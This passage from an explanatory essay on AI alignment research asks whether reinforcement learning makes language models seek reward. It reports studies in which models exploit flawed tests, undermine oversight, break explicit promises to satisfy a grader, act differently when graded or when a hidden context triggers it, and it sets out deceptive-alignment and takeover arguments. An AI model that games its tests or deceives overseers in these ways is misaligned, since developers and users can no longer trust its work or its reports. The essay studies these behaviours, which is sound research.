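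Højmark and colleagues add that tracking the grader works across many environments, whereas a habit like running to the right helps in only a few. Training on more varied tasks may therefore strengthen grader-tracking. When the grader is right, a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so the reward provides no signal for removing the reward-seeking.

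Turner responds that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. A model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests has found an unintended way to pass them, but that doesn't show that it values the reward number or would tamper with it. The distinction is sound but only partly reassuring, because a model that doesn't pursue reward can still pursue something its developers would dislike. Critics point out that ruling out reward as the model's goal is no reason to expect it to pursue the goal its developers intended.

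The weakest part of Turner's original argument is its assumption that a model starts without any thoughts about reward. This is true of the robot, but a language model has been pretrained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before its first reinforcement learning update. Its first batch of samples can already involve reasoning about what the grader will reward. If that reasoning leads to high scores, training strengthens it through the mechanism Turner describes. He has since accepted this point, and in 2025 he rated direct reward optimisation as more likely than he had in 2022.

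He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that reliably tries to influence the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could edit its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

### Algorithms that plan

Nothing in the policy gradient consults the reward once training is over. PPO does learn to estimate future reward, but for language models it normally uses the estimate only to set weights during training. Other kinds of reinforcement learning keep such an estimate and act on it:

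action = the a with the highest Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted total reward after taking action a in situation s. AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, searches ahead through possible moves and uses a network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It is much more natural to say that systems like these aim at reward themselves.

Bostrom described systems that learn to evaluate states and actions, so an argument about REINFORCE doesn't fully answer him. Critics also argue that as AlphaZero searches further, errors in its network's evaluations matter less, and its choices approach those that maximise the true reward. Turner replies that AlphaZero gets much of its strength from the learned evaluations, which may reflect things that merely correlated with winning. Both could be right, the critics about extensive search and Turner about more limited search.

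The two kinds of algorithm also differ less when a language model reasons at length before it answers. The model can list several actions in its written reasoning, predict the result of each and choose the best. The policy gradient doesn't limit what the model computes while producing a response, so an algorithm without a planner can still train a model to plan.

### Online and offline training

SFT can directly teach only the behaviour in its demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover behaviour that nobody would have demonstrated. In 2016, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

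Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the tests in 0.1% of its attempts, and the tests reject every honest solution. The model learns slowly while successes are rare, but it eventually exploits the tests every time. This happens even though no person put an exploit in the training data.

Some people conclude that the important divide is between online training and offline training on a fixed dataset, with or without rewards. They say that offline reinforcement learning is surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards. This is probably because the data gives the model little evidence that behaviour missing from the dataset would be rewarded. Critics reply that staying close to the data also prevents the model from discovering anything new, which is why developers want online training.

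The distinction between online and offline training fits the mathematics better than the distinction between reinforcement learning and SFT. Offline training also has a practical advantage, since people can inspect a fixed dataset before training on it, though they may miss bad behaviour in it. Many demonstrations now come from models that reinforcement learning has already shaped, such as most of those in R1's second round of SFT. Training on them is offline, but it copies behaviour that online training selected.

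### Is imitating people safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation more directly. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced system trained to imitate people should imitate them well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

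They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion:

| Argument | How imitation is supposed to go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part of the system that decides what to think about seeks more resources, to predict better | Its decisions have only ever affected the computation, so the simplest model of their effects ends there |
| Cartesian demon | The system suspects that intelligent beings produce its data, and copies the well-timed errors they plant | A hypothesis without these beings explains the same data more simply |
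| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve X optimally" is simpler to learn than "achieve X as a person would" | Human plans are easy to tell apart from optimal ones, and the system has to fit all of the data |
| Character destiny | The system continues a story in which an AI takes over the world | A human author couldn't write a plan that works in reality |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which then plans for itself | The planner's output serves as a prediction, and nothing carries it out as a plan |
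| Deceptive alignment | A hidden agent imitates people during training and pursues its own goal later | Training should replace a part that only ever approves the imitation |

Like Turner's reasoning, the last reply is based on what the gradient would strengthen. Suppose one part of the network computes what a person would do, and another determines whether to output that. During training, the second part's answer must always be "yes". A constant "yes" would produce the same outputs, so training should gradually turn the second part into something simpler or more useful. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends partly on the network's architecture. They also note that the original deceptive alignment argument concerned policy-gradient training, so people who apply it to imitation need a separate argument.

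Their conclusion about reinforcement learning is less reassuring than Turner's. They think imitation learners differ sharply from reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The two methods can differ this way despite sharing an update formula, because SFT stops when the model matches the demonstrator, while the policy gradient has no human distribution to match.

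The argument covers less of current practice than its title might suggest. It assumes that the demonstrations come from people and that the system imitates them accurately. A model that copies a reinforcement-learning model's solutions meets at most the second condition. The argument concerns only extinction, so it doesn't exclude smaller harms that people commit. It also has limited bearing on a million fast copies of an imitated person working together, since no human has been in that position.

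### Reward hacking learned by SFT and by RL

The available experiments don't support the idea that SFT is safer than reinforcement learning even when both teach the same bad behaviour. We would expect SFT to be safer if the name of the training method were a good guide to a model's goals.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Taylor and colleagues found similar effects, known as emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks. Neither kind of training needs a reward or samples from the model itself.

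MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread in 2025 after reinforcement learning in coding environments with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat the tests became more misaligned in other settings, including by attempting to undermine oversight. These results show that both methods can turn a narrow bad habit into broader misalignment, but they don't show which method is worse, since the studies used different models and data.

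The Anthropic researchers also found that when a system prompt during training described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned. Other researchers had introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, for supervised fine-tuning.

Jose and Stastny tested it again by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems. They made the test cases incorrect so that correct solutions would fail and only exploits would earn reward. The system prompt hinted at the exploits, so the experiment shows what a model learns from hacking but not whether it would find hacks unaided. They ran each condition five times and combined ten measures into a misalignment score.

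Some models were trained with a prompt stating that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never did. Models that learned to hack without this prompt became clearly more misaligned.

Both conditions used the same reward rule but different prompts x in ∇log π(y | x), so the model presumably had different reasons for producing an exploit. Training strengthened cheating that the prompt had permitted in one condition and cheating that it hadn't permitted in the other. This is good evidence for Turner's claim that the effect of reward depends on what it reinforces, but poor evidence that reinforcement learning is safe, because the ordinary prompt produced the misalignment.

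A further experiment shows that the starting model matters. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

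A follow-up experiment tested whether a new association could be created, rather than an old one changed. After the model was trained on documents saying that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, the same reinforcement learning made it more consequentialist. It had no such effect on the original model. The coding reward had nothing to do with ethics, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned.

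The weights did predict one feature of these runs. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every response succeeds, so misalignment should stop rising once the hacking rate approaches 100%. In the models trained on the first set of documents, misalignment stayed flat from that point.

The benefit of the training prompt is less certain than these results suggest. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment. The 2026 paper *Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model that behaves well under an ordinary prompt might still behave badly in a context that resembles its training.

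### Whether models reason about their graders

Turner's original argument gave little reason to expect models to think about the grader more often as training goes on. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study how often models reason about how someone will score or supervise a task. OpenAI's account of the work reports that such reasoning increased during parts of the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, during similar training, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward rather than direct instructions.

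A model may reason about a grader without seeking its approval. It might mention the grader out of habit, or use "reward" as shorthand for doing well. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

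They applied this method to checkpoints of o3 from before any safety training. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Content of the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards task completion, leadership prefers honesty | 40 | 87 |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers task completion | 24 | 9 |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

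The late checkpoint sided with the grader 87% of the time in one condition and 91% in the other. A fixed habit of completing tasks can't explain this, because the model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its tendency to favour the grader over users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, though by varying amounts. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preferences changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to synthetic documents.

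Training a model specifically to hack rewards had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, switching the grader's supposed preference shifted behaviour towards that preference by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 afterwards.

These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to its grader. They don't show that the update formula guarantees reward-seeking, and the o3 comparison is between early and late reinforcement learning, not between reinforcement learning and SFT. Safety training came later, so the released model may behave differently.

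Written reasoning was a poor guide to the change in behaviour. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, a much smaller difference than the one in the table. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one reply describes a similar preoccupation with the grader in ordinary coding tasks, but almost no such reasoning in some environments.

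People still disagree about whether any of this amounts to a goal. In the debate around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that Claude Opus acts more like a system obeying an overpowering urge than one trying to satisfy a user or judge. The other side cites the experiments with opposite documents as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. An urge that responds this flexibly to new information has nearly the same practical effects as a goal. But Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that uses approval to get something else, and those two models could behave very differently when no grader is present.
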